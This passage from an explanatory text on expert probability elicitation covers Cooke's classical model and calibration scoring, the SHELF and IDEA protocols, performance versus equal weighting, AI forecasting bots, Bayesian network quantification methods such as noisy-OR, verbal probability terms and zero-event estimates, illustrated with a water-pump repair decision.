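According to Hemming and colleagues, nobody has developed the Brier score into a formal scheme for weighting experts. The most widely used scheme is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues introduced in the late 1980s. Each expert answers the questions the decision depends on and some calibration questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For calibration, the water company could ask about measurements on pumps it is due to dismantle next month.

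For each quantity, the expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. She thinks the true value has a 5 per cent chance of being below the first, a 50 per cent chance of being below the second and a 95 per cent chance of being below the third. The three percentiles define four bins with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If she is well calibrated, the true values should fall into the bins in roughly these proportions.

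*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how the calibration score measures the mismatch. If p is a bin's stated probability and s is the share of true answers that fall into it, the analyst calculates s × ln(s/p) for each bin, counting an empty bin as zero. The analyst then adds the four results and multiplies the total by twice the number of questions. For a well-calibrated expert with many independent questions, the result follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability, under this distribution, of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

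If the true answers to an assessor's ten questions fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the bins, the two outer bins contribute 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.139, and the two inner bins contribute 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.094. The total is 0.044, which becomes 0.89 when multiplied by 20, and the chi-square curve converts this to a score of 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten questions, because a perfect match would need half an answer in each outer bin. For an assessor with 3, 2, 2, 3, the total is 0.751, which becomes 15.0, and the score is about 0.002. The table shows other patterns.

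| Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The score depends on all four bins, so good answers can lower it. When the truth equals the stated median exactly, the model counts it in the lower of the two middle bins. Hemming and colleagues point out that an expert who named the exact truth as her median nine times out of ten could have bin counts of 1, 9, 0, 0 and be scored as badly calibrated. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into the difference between scores such as 0.83 and 0.39, and suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good.

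An expert can also score 0.55 with ranges so wide that they always contain the truth. The model therefore has a second measure, the information score, which rises as she concentrates her probability. The analyst first sets a background range wide enough to hold all the experts' percentiles and the truth, usually with an extra 10 per cent at each end. If the quantity is a proportion, the range can run from 0 to 1. For each bin, the analyst divides the bin's probability by the fraction of the background range it covers, takes the logarithm, and multiplies the result by the bin's probability. The analyst then adds the results for the four bins.

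Suppose the pump expert's percentiles for the share of older pumps that are failing are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.47, which fit the curve from the previous section. Her bins take up 0.05, 0.15, 0.27 and 0.53 of the range, and her information score is 0.61. A colleague who gives 0.06, 0.10 and 0.14 scores 2.03. To set the weights, the analyst averages each expert's information scores over all the calibration questions.

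An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score if the calibration score reaches a cut-off, and is zero otherwise. If 0.61 and 2.03 are also the two experts' average information scores, and the true answers fell 1, 4, 4, 1 across her four intervals and 3, 2, 2, 3 across his, her product is about 0.5 and his is about 0.004. She would get more than 99 per cent of the weight even without a cut-off. This is typical because information scores within a study usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, as Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*. An expert therefore can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

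The cut-off gives experts a reason to answer honestly. According to *Appendix 1. Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, which draws on Cooke's 1991 book, the combined score is strictly proper in the long run only with a cut-off. The Brier score, by contrast, rewards honesty on every question. The theory doesn't determine the cut-off's value, so the analyst tries each expert's calibration score in turn. Each cut-off produces a different combined distribution. The analyst scores these distributions on the calibration questions as if each were another expert, then uses the one with the best combined score. In a variant called item weights, an expert's weight also changes from question to question, falling where her range is unusually wide.

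The weights could decide what the water company does. Suppose the colleague's probabilities for sound, worn and failing are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. His test sum is 1.5, so he would wait, while the expert's 2.4 favours a repair. With equal weights, the combined sum is 1.95, which narrowly favours waiting. It favours a repair if the expert gets more than five ninths of the weight. However, the classical model in its usual form only handles continuous quantities. Hanea and Nane mention a version for probabilities of separate states, but it needs many more calibration questions and few people have used it. The company would do better to ask both experts what share of similar pumps is in each condition.

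Colson and Cooke describe a study of how much invasive species brought by ships had cost the Great Lakes region of the United States. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions about matters such as the weight of fish landed in 2006, which official reports had not yet published. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion. Only two experts received any weight, 65 and 35 per cent. Their combined distribution scored 0.93 for calibration, compared with 0.04 for all nine weighted equally. The median estimates of damage were similar either way, but equal weighting made the ranges 34 per cent wider on average.

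### Talking it over: SHELF and IDEA

In the classical model, experts don't discuss their answers. Other protocols, or set procedures for elicitation, rely on discussion. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compare several protocols for use in health care.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, is one way to combine experts' judgements. Each expert first gives a probability distribution privately. The group then meets, usually in person, and a facilitator explores why the answers differ. If the experts still disagree, the facilitator asks how a rational impartial observer would describe the group's views. The group agrees on a single distribution for that observer, so nobody has to give up a personal opinion. In one application, clinicians estimated the long-term survival of people with multiple myeloma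 after a new cell therapy, starting from the results of a shorter study.

For the pump, such a meeting might reveal that the colleague hadn't seen the latest vibration records. An observer who knew this would move towards the expert's view, but a plain average of their first answers can't take it into account. Discussion also lets a confident speaker dominate, and Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can make the final distribution too narrow. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) note in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that newer versions of SHELF use an average if the group can't agree.

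The IDEA protocol also includes discussion but doesn't seek agreement. Its name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, describe the steps:

1. Each expert investigates the question and makes a private estimate.
2. The experts see one another's estimates and discuss the differences, by email, online or in person.
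3. Each makes a second estimate, which is anonymous, so nobody has to defend it or fall in line with a senior colleague.
4. The analyst combines the second estimates, usually with equal weights.

In one use of IDEA, experts estimated how likely children with bronchiolitis were to need hospital admission under each of two treatments. Researchers then used their average estimates to decide how many patients a clinical trial needed.

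Discussion makes the experts' errors more alike, which reduces the benefit of averaging. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues think the extra information outweighs this loss, and in their forecasting data the dependence between answers was about the same before and after discussion. Data from other IDEA exercises suggest that experts stay close to their first answers unless they hear a good reason to change them.

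Nobody has compared SHELF, IDEA and the classical model in an experiment large enough to rank them. Hanea, Hemming and Nane mention a study in which SHELF's agreed answer was better than any of the three experts' first answers, but three experts are too few to settle much. The choice between the methods is therefore mostly practical. Soares and colleagues think SHELF may suit questions with little evidence, where experts can learn from each other. They advise against seeking consensus when the purpose is to decide what to research next, because it may hide disagreement that research could resolve.

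### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Equal weights are the natural alternative to Cooke's weights, because they need no calibration questions. One reason to measure performance is that many experts do badly. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of 320 experts had calibration scores above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Reputation doesn't identify the good ones. In the research they review, experts' rankings of one another matched experience and publications but not performance.

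Performance weights usually outperform equal weights when analysts test them on the same questions used to set the weights. They had the better combined score in 31 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. Their lead is smaller on calibration alone. In 63 studies with at least ten calibration questions, Hanea and Nane found performance weights clearly better in 32, equal weights clearly better in 5, and neither clearly better in the other 26.

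Tests of this kind, known as in-sample tests, favour the weighted combination because the analyst chose its weights to suit the same answers. A fairer test holds some questions back. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi did this for 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions in total, in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020). In a study with ten questions, they calculated the weights from eight, scored the combinations on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. In an earlier version of the test, they had the better score in 26 of 33.

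All of that advantage came from narrower distributions. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Neither figure is concerning, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. A company that cared only about calibration would have no reason here to prefer performance weights, but one that needed precise estimates would, because doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90 per cent range.

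Cooke and colleagues also checked single best estimates. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted combination and 1.46 times as large as those of the equally weighted combination. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging whole distributions and then taking the median, which needs no calibration questions. Weighting the experts by performance reduced the typical error by only about another 12 per cent.

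In one of the studies, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to the true figure of 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average a lot. Cooke reports in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026) that experts' errors include so many extreme ones that the average error may never converge, however many experts are added.

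Averaging percentiles is also risky for ranges. If one expert's 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth. Averaged percentiles had calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, whereas the lowest score for equally weighted distributions was 0.04.

Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, though they have published their data. Hemming and colleagues, who mainly work with IDEA, tried his weights on judgements about the Great Barrier Reef by 58 experts in eight groups. The median combined score was 0.41 with equal weights and 0.50 or 0.60 with the two kinds of optimised weights, again because the distributions were narrower. But in some groups, the optimised combination gave less accurate best estimates than the middle-ranked individual did.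 Hemming and colleagues conclude that weighting can help but that nobody can count on it in advance.

### The case against calibration questions

Critics object that ten or so questions are too few to tell skill from luck. With the reef study's 13 questions, the highest possible calibration score is 0.93, and one more true answer outside an expert's ranges cut that to 0.53. Hanea and Nane show by simulation that the chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with ten questions. They recommend at least 15, whereas older advice was eight to ten.

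Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report a more basic form of this criticism, that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If the differences were only luck, the real panels would have gaps between the best experts and the rest similar to those in the shuffled panels. They did not, and the probability of getting such a result by chance was between one in a million and one in a trillion. This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others across a whole set of panels, but it doesn't show that ten questions can identify the best expert in a particular panel.

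The calibration questions may also have little to do with the decision. Someone can be good at predicting bearing wear and poor at judging whether a pump will last the winter. General-knowledge questions don't help. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on them, and that their scores don't predict how well they perform in their own field. Hanea and Nane recommend asking for forecasts on the same subject and in the same format as the real questions. When this is impossible, analysts use the most similar questions they can find. In a study of a parasite newly found in one species of oyster, they asked about the same parasite in another species and a related parasite in the first species.

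Holding questions back can't resolve this objection, because the test still uses calibration questions. A direct test would need the true answers to the questions the experts were hired to answer, and these rarely become available. None of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies had them, and only 2 of 45 earlier studies did.

To score the experts, somebody also has to find questions they can't look up, and other specialists have to check those questions. The experts then spend time on answers that nobody needs for the decision, and the model may still give most of the experts zero weight, as it did with seven of the nine in the Great Lakes study. Hanea and Nane reply that zero weight doesn't mean an expert is worthless, because everyone's answers help to set the background range, and others on the panel have often already supplied the same knowledge.

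Hanea, Hemming and Nane give a better reason to ask calibration questions despite the extra work: the answers let the analyst check any combination of the experts' judgements, including an equally weighted one. Without them, the company can't tell whether its experts' average is any good. For a single pump, it could reasonably average a few opinions and check whether changing the weights changes the decision. A company making the same decision about hundreds of pumps would have more reason to test its experts, and could soon compare their answers with what it found in the pumps it dismantled.

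### Artificial forecasters

Forecasting tournaments don't have this shortage of questions, because they ask about many public events whose outcomes will soon be known. They now include AI systems, or "bots". *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points a question, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In July 2026, the organisers of ForecastBench, which compares AI models with people who have outstanding forecasting records, concluded that the models had probably reached parity.

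The bots' results also bear on the weighting dispute. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points a question, a much larger gap than for the ten best. Choosing forecasters by performance therefore worked much better than averaging everyone, although some of that advantage may come from selecting the bots after their results were known. Bots can also answer as many calibration questions as the company can find. But a good record on public events is only indirect evidence about pumps, so the company would have to test a bot on questions about its own equipment, as it would a human expert.

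## Models that need thousands of probabilities

The methods described so far suit a model with a few uncertain quantities. Other models have dozens of variables that affect one another, and need more probabilities than anyone could obtain with wheels, bets or group discussions. Such a model is usually a Bayesian network, a graph in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. Each variable has a table of conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the pump is failing if it is old and vibrates heavily. Together, the tables determine the probability of every combination of values, so a computer can use the observations in a case to calculate probabilities for the unobserved variables.

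The tables grow quickly because each one needs a row for every combination of its causes' states. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause needs two probabilities, one for when the cause is present and one for when it is absent. Each further yes-or-no cause doubles the number, so ten causes need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, probabilities. In general, the number of rows is the product of the causes' numbers of states. Each row needs one probability fewer than the effect has states, because the probabilities in a row add up to 1 and the last follows from the others. The pump has three states, so with ten yes-or-no causes it would need two probabilities in each of 1,024 rows, or 2,048 in total.

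There are seldom enough records to fill such a table. To have ten pumps for each of the 1,024 combinations, the company would need more than 10,000 pumps, spread evenly over the rows. Model builders therefore rely heavily on experts. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) cites two reviews of published networks. Among 69 models for environmental risk assessment, 18 took their probabilities from experts and none from data, and another 41 used both. Among 44 models of the benefits people get from ecosystems, 13 used experts and no data, 23 used both, and only 8 used data alone.

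### The oesophageal cancer network

In the 1990s, researchers at Utrecht University began working with the two Netherlands Cancer Institute specialists mentioned earlier to build a network that would help doctors choose treatments for cancer of the oesophagus. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013), which dates from 1999, is the project's first account of its search for probabilities. The network had more than 70 variables and needed almost 3,000 probabilities. The team started with the part that works out how far a patient's cancer has advanced, which had 40 variables and needed about a thousand.

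The disease is rare in the Netherlands, so the team could not collect enough patient records to estimate the probabilities. It kept the records it had for testing the network. The medical literature contained many figures, but the team could use hardly any of them. *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002), a longer account, explains why. A paper might report that 70 per cent of patients with this cancer smoke, when the network needed the probability that a smoker gets the cancer. Other papers gave the frequency of a symptom among people with some condition but not among people without it, or studied a different kind of patient.

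That left the two specialists, who had little experience of putting numbers on their knowledge. Lotteries took too long and often seemed unethical, and frequency questions failed because the disease was so rare. The marked scale was quicker, but the line was labelled only at 0, 50 and 100, which gave them "very little to go by". When they marked several probabilities on the same line, they tended to space them evenly, as people usually do. The questions were also in mathematical notation, and the specialists kept confusing the two sides of the bar in a conditional probability. The team thinks more training would have prevented some of these problems, but doesn't think it would have made lotteries fast enough for thousands of questions. The team spent more than a year on these attempts.

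The method that replaced them puts each question in ordinary words. One question, in shortened form, reads: consider a patient with a polypoid tumour less than 5 cm long; how likely is it that the tumour has grown into the muscle layer of the oesophagus, but no further? Beside each question is a vertical line labelled with numbers and words, and the specialists could mark their answer anywhere along it. Questions whose answers had to add up to 100 per cent lay side by side on the table. The specialists answered the easiest first and divided the remaining percentage among the others.

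The specialists gave 150 to 200 answers an hour while working through the questions. The first part of the network, with about 900 probabilities, took five interviews of about two hours each, so the overall average was closer to 90 an hour. The method saved the specialists' time partly by giving more work to the analysts, who spent about ten hours preparing for each interview and two to five hours processing the answers.

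The words on the scale came from four studies, whose participants included people from medicine. In the first, people listed the expressions they commonly used for probability, and the team kept the seven most frequent. In the second, other people put the seven in order and largely agreed. In the third, people compared the expressions in pairs and judged how close in meaning they were. The team used these distances to place the words between 0 and 100 per cent:

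| Expression (translated from Dutch) | Approximate position |
|---|---|
| Certain | 100% |
| Probable | 85% |
| Expected | 75% |
| Fifty-fifty | 50% |
| Uncertain | 25% |
| Improbable | 15% |
| Impossible | 0% |

The fourth study found that people made the same decisions whether they received the probabilities as words or as numbers.

The two specialists nevertheless read "improbable" differently, as 5 per cent or less, because oncologists hardly ever tell a patient that something is impossible and say "improbable" instead. They could still mark what they meant because the numbers were also in view. They said they thought in words when unsure and in numbers when the case was familiar.

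It is less clear that the words improved their answers. Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, asked 86 Dutch family doctors to assess everyday medical cases on scales with words, numbers or both. The type of scale did not significantly affect the doctors' probabilities or their confidence in them. The least experienced doctors tended to prefer words and the most experienced preferred numbers, which is a reason to offer both.

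### Shortcuts, and how well the network worked

The specialists began to answer some interview questions by comparison. After giving the probabilities for one type of tumour, they said that patients with another type were "10 per cent worse off". The analysts took this to mean that 10 per cent of the patients at each level of severity would move to the next level. If the pump expert said the same about pumps with heavy vibration, her probability of 0.45 for a sound pump would fall by 0.045 to 0.405. The probability for a worn pump would gain that 0.045 and lose 0.035, giving 0.36, and the probability for a failing pump would rise to 0.235. One such remark, which the team calls a trend, gives a whole row of the table, and the row still adds up to 1. Trends supplied 27 per cent of the first part's 900 probabilities.

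The team could compare 368 of the probabilities with patient records. In 68 per cent of these cases, the specialists' figure lay inside the 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the records. If their figures had been exactly right, about 95 per cent should have. However, the formula gives an interval of zero width when the recorded frequency is 0 or 100 per cent, so an answer of 1 per cent counts as a miss if the records show 0. The specialists were also somewhat drawn to the numbers printed on the scale. Leaving aside 0 and 1, a fifth of the direct answers fell exactly on one of the five remaining printed values.

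A network can still work with rough numbers, and the analysts had told the specialists that they would refine the most influential ones later. In the 1999 test, the network's most probable stage matched the medical record for 94 of 155 patients (61 per cent). In the first test in the 2002 paper, it matched for 80 of 156 (51 per cent). The team then checked every patient's data, including those the network had staged correctly. Ten recorded stages were wrong, and many records listed a spread of the cancer but not the test that had found it. After the team corrected the data and added three variables for missing tests, the network staged 132 of 156 patients correctly (85 per cent).

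The improvement came from better data and a better graph, while the specialists' original probabilities stayed largely the same. But the team made the changes after studying the same patients it used for the second test, so 85 per cent may be too high for new patients. Always naming the most common stage would have been right for 30 per cent of the tested patients.

Counting correct stages also hides near-ties. The network gave one patient's true stage a probability of 0.36 and another stage 0.35, which counted as correct. It gave a second patient's true stage 0.37 and another stage 0.38, which counted as wrong. Van der Gaag and Renooij therefore calculated a Brier score in *Probabilistic Networks as Probabilistic Forecasters* (2003), this time adding the squared errors over all six stages, so the worst possible score is 2. The network averaged 0.29. Giving every stage the same probability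 would have scored 0.83, and using each stage's share of the recorded cases would have scored 0.76.

### What people mean by "likely"

If an expert gives only a word, the analyst has to guess the number. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), Ebert, Miller and colleagues asked 19 of Scotland's 24 professional avalanche forecasters how many of 100 slopes would avalanche if triggering was "likely". Their answers ranged from 8 to 64, and ten of the 19 said 50 or fewer. For "very likely", the answers ranged from 28 to 90. Ebert and colleagues suggest that some forecasters regard even a 10 per cent chance as high, because avalanches are rare and dangerous. A maintenance engineer could easily use "likely" in the same way for a burst main.

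Readers of medicine leaflets err in the other direction. *Words or numbers?* combines trials in which people who read that a side effect was "common" put its probability about 35 percentage points higher than people who read a number. Asking each expert to translate her own words into numbers is safer than using a general table, because interpretations of a word vary more between people than within one person. However, while *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews in which individuals were consistent, it also cites studies in which their interpretations changed with the context.

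Some organisations try to solve the problem by giving each phrase an official range, but the ranges differ. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent in US intelligence reports. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it means 60 to 90 per cent for NATO and 66 to 100 per cent for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested how well the American vocabulary works. They showed 924 people sentences from intelligence reports and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant. They measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5 to 20 per cent. If a reader says 1 to 15, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53 per cent.

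| What readers saw | Average overlap with official range | Best estimates inside official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words and a link to the official table | 39% | 64% |
| Words with the range in a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

A separate table helped little, mainly because fewer than half of the readers with the link opened it. Printing the range in the sentence worked much better. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), a larger experiment with 1,202 people, likewise found that numbers, with or without words, produced better agreement than words alone.

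Defining probability words numerically has worked less well in climate reports. Wintle and colleagues cite a study by David Budescu and colleagues in which readers' best estimates fell inside the IPCC's range 21 per cent of the time with words only, 19 per cent with access to the table of definitions and 30 per cent with the range in brackets. One reason may be that the IPCC's ranges overlap, which many readers don't expect. "Likely" covers everything above 66 per cent, including the "very likely" range, which starts at 90. Readers' beliefs about climate change also affected how they interpreted the words.

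Even a vocabulary that everyone follows may be too coarse for a decision. Suppose the pump expert says the pump is "very unlikely" to be failing, in the American sense, and keeps her probability of 0.35 that it is worn. The probability of failing could then be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.20, which puts the test sum between 1.65 and 2.4. The company should wait at one end of that range and repair at the other, so the analyst still has to ask for a number.

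### Noisy-OR: eleven numbers instead of 1,024

Asking fewer questions often helps more than asking them faster. The noisy-OR model reduces the number of questions by assuming that causes act separately. Each cause that is present has only some probability of producing the effect, whereas in an ordinary OR any one cause always produces it.

Suppose a pump's bearing can overheat because of misalignment, overload or poor lubrication. The expert judges that each acting alone would overheat it with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, respectively. She also gives 0.05 for all unlisted causes together. The bearing stays cool only if none of the causes present, listed or unlisted, overheats it. With misalignment and poor lubrication, the probability that it stays cool is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.38, so the probability of overheating is 0.62. With all three listed causes, the probability of overheating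 is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.73, and with none of them it is 0.05.

Four numbers therefore fill all eight rows of the table. In general, if c₀ is the number for unlisted causes and c₁ to cₖ are the numbers for the causes present, the probability of the effect is 1 − (1 − c₀)(1 − c₁)…(1 − cₖ). With ten causes, eleven numbers fill all 1,024 rows.

The analyst has to word the questions carefully. If the expert imagines real pumps whose only listed fault is misalignment, some of them will overheat for unlisted reasons, and her answer should be 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.24. Entering 0.24 instead of 0.2 would count the unlisted causes twice. The analyst can recover 0.2 by calculating 1 − (1 − 0.24) / 0.95. The probability for unlisted causes also needs particular care, because even experienced mechanics underestimated the probability of "all other problems" in the fault-tree study.

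The model needs so few numbers because it makes strong assumptions. Every variable must be either present or absent, each cause must be able to produce the effect by itself, and its chance of doing so must not depend on which other causes are present. So the model can't represent causes that are much worse together than their separate probabilities imply. In the example, it gives a 0.67 probability of overheating when a bearing is both overloaded and poorly lubricated. If the engineer knows that such a bearing almost always overheats, she can't raise that figure without changing the probabilities for the separate causes. The model also can't represent a cause that protects against another.

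An extension called noisy-MAX handles variables with more than two states, but it still usually needs a state that means "absent". For the pump, that state could be "sound", but a variable such as staff skill, with the states low, medium and high, has no natural equivalent.

### Changing the graph

An analyst can also ask fewer questions by removing the arrow from the least influential cause, which halves the table if that cause has two states. Experts can usually identify this cause easily. The analyst can also group similar causes and summarise each group with a new variable. If ten yes-or-no causes form two groups of five, each summarised by a yes-or-no variable, the three tables need 32 + 32 + 4 = 68 probabilities. Causes in different groups can then affect each other's influence only through the two summary variables, so causes that interact strongly belong in the same group.

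Drury and colleagues compared such methods on a network for heart disease, built from the health records of about 205,000 Spanish workers. They looked for the closest approximation each method could give to the table for anxiety, which has four causes and 24 probabilities. They report the total error over the 24 rows, and the last column here converts it to an average per row.

| Method | Probabilities needed | Average error in the probability of anxiety |
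|---|---|---|
| Merge all causes into one yes-or-no condition | 2 | 0.053 |
| Merge two causes into one | 8 | 0.021 |
| Give each cause its own separate mechanism | 9 | 0.023 |
| Remove one cause | 12 | 0.027 |
| Let groups of causes share a mechanism | 14 | 0.015 |

Noisy-OR is a stricter version of the third method. Merging two causes did better than removing one and needed fewer numbers. Even an error of 0.02 can be a large share of the true figure, because anxiety was often improbable in this population. The errors are also the smallest possible. A computer chose the numbers, and in most cases the way of combining the causes, to match a table it already had, and an expert without such a table would do worse.

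Other methods keep all the causes but need expert answers for only part of the table. *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them in a software organisation that was choosing product features and screen designs. In the weighted sum algorithm, experts give a weight for each cause and probabilities for the combinations of causes they can most easily imagine, and a formula fills in the remaining rows. The ranked nodes method places ordered states such as low, medium and high along a line from 0 to 1, combines the causes' positions using weights, and then spreads probability around the result.

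The first method gave the result that experts expected in 13 of 15 test scenarios, and the second in 8. Both ranked the options that the organisation had chosen near the top. But the two methods produced very different probabilities. Perkusich and colleagues measured the gap as the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The median was 0.30 for the features and 0.34 for the designs, and for one design it was 0.89. For the pump, a shift of 0.10 is enough to remove Repair's lead. An organisation that only wants a shortlist could use either method, but one that will multiply the probabilities by utilities has to check the probabilities first. Some researchers have begun to try language models as a source of probabilities, and the same applies to those.

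## Probabilities from a handful of observations

Companies usually have a few records as well as opinions. Suppose the water company has dismantled twelve pumps of the same make and age, and found nine sound, three worn and none failing. The raw frequencies are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the test sum is 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0 = 1. This is well below 2, which favours waiting, whereas the expert's opinion gave 2.4, which favoured a repair.

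The zero is the exact share in the sample, but it is a poor input to the decision. It fixes the expected utility of Wait at 90, however bad a breakdown would be. Yet if one in ten of these pumps were failing, there would still be a 0.9¹², or 0.28, probability that a sample of twelve included none of them. A zero is even worse in a Bayesian network because the computer multiplies probabilities, so no later observation can raise it, even smoke from the bearing.

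### How high the failing share could be

One remedy is to work out which failure rates the sample makes implausible. If a share π of all such pumps are failing, the probability of finding none in twelve is (1 − π)¹². Setting this equal to 0.05 gives π = 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 0.22. If the true share were any higher, fewer than 5 per cent of samples of twelve would contain no failing pump. The value 0.22 is called the 95 per cent upper confidence bound.

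The rule of three is a shortcut that puts the bound at 3/n for a sample of n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − π is about −π when π is small. For twelve pumps it gives 0.25, which is a little too high. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, but only for more than 30 patients. At 30, the exact bound is 0.095 and the rule gives 0.10.

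The exact formula can also help plan how many observations to collect. Carter and Woolson (2004) apply it to cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31 per cent of patients at a certain dose, in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. If researchers give seven patients an additional treatment meant to prevent this and none loses hearing, they can be 90 per cent confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31 per cent. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such a small study that a treatment is harmless. By the same formula, the water company would have to open 59 pumps and find none failing to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in twenty of its pumps are failing.

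Entering the upper bound in the decision table as a precaution can exaggerate the case for repair. With 0.22 for failing and the raw 0.25 for worn, the test sum rises to 2.10, which favours a repair. With upper bounds for both states (0.53 for worn), the sum rises to 3.21 and the probability left for sound is only 0.25, although nine of the twelve pumps were sound.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that bounds chosen to be conservative may backfire in decision calculations. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5 per cent. The rule of three also gets complicated once an event has occurred, so people tend to use it for some options and a different method for others, which makes the comparison incoherent. Drug companies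 have to use the rule to state the frequency of side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make those side effects look more common than they are.

### Default priors

Bayes' theorem provides an estimate instead of a bound. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the failing share before seeing the data. The analyst then multiplies the prior at each possible share by the probability of the data given that share, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. This gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data. A beta prior with parameters a and b makes the arithmetic simple. If r of n pumps are failing, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a + r and b + n − r, and its mean is (a + r)/(a + b + n). The prior therefore has the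 same effect as having already seen a + b pumps, of which a were failing.

An analyst who doesn't want to use an opinion can choose a default prior. The uniform prior has a = b = 1 and makes every share equally likely. Pierre-Simon Laplace used such priors to represent ignorance (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025, *The Bayesian Way*). If failing is treated as a yes-or-no event, the uniform prior gives an estimate of 1/14, or 0.071. The Jeffreys prior has a = b = 0.5 and gives 0.5/13, or 0.038. Harold Jeffreys derived it from a rule whose results don't depend on whether the analyst works with shares, odds or some other scale. A third default, with a = b = 0, returns the raw zero, and its posterior is not a proper probability distribution.

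The Jeffreys prior is concentrated near 0 and 1, so a sample with no failing pumps pulls the estimate closer to 0 than it would under the uniform prior. After the twelve pumps, the Jeffreys prior gives a 38 per cent probability that fewer than one pump in a hundred is failing, compared with 12 per cent for the uniform prior. The 95 per cent upper limit is 0.15 with the Jeffreys prior and 0.21 with the uniform prior, which is close to the confidence bound. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that, among common default priors, only the uniform and one proposed by Zellner agree with the rule of three.

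The choice between default priors matters most when there are few data, because the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency. The prior's weight is (a + b)/(a + b + n). With the uniform prior, that weight is one seventh for twelve pumps and less than 0.2 per cent for 1,200. If the company opened 1,200 pumps and found none failing, the gap between the two estimates of the failing share would shrink from 0.033 to 0.0004. But the uniform estimate would still be about twice the Jeffreys one, which could matter if a breakdown would be catastrophic.

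The estimate also depends on the number of categories. With three states, the uniform prior adds one imaginary pump to each, so the estimate for failing becomes 1/15 instead of 1/14. If the analyst splits "failing" into "failing bearing" and "failing seal", the two together get 2/16, nearly double, without any new evidence. (Experts' answers shift in the same way when an analyst splits a category.) Even so, Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, defends the uniform prior for several categories and shows that an alternative prior meant for all purposes is inadequate when some counts are zero.

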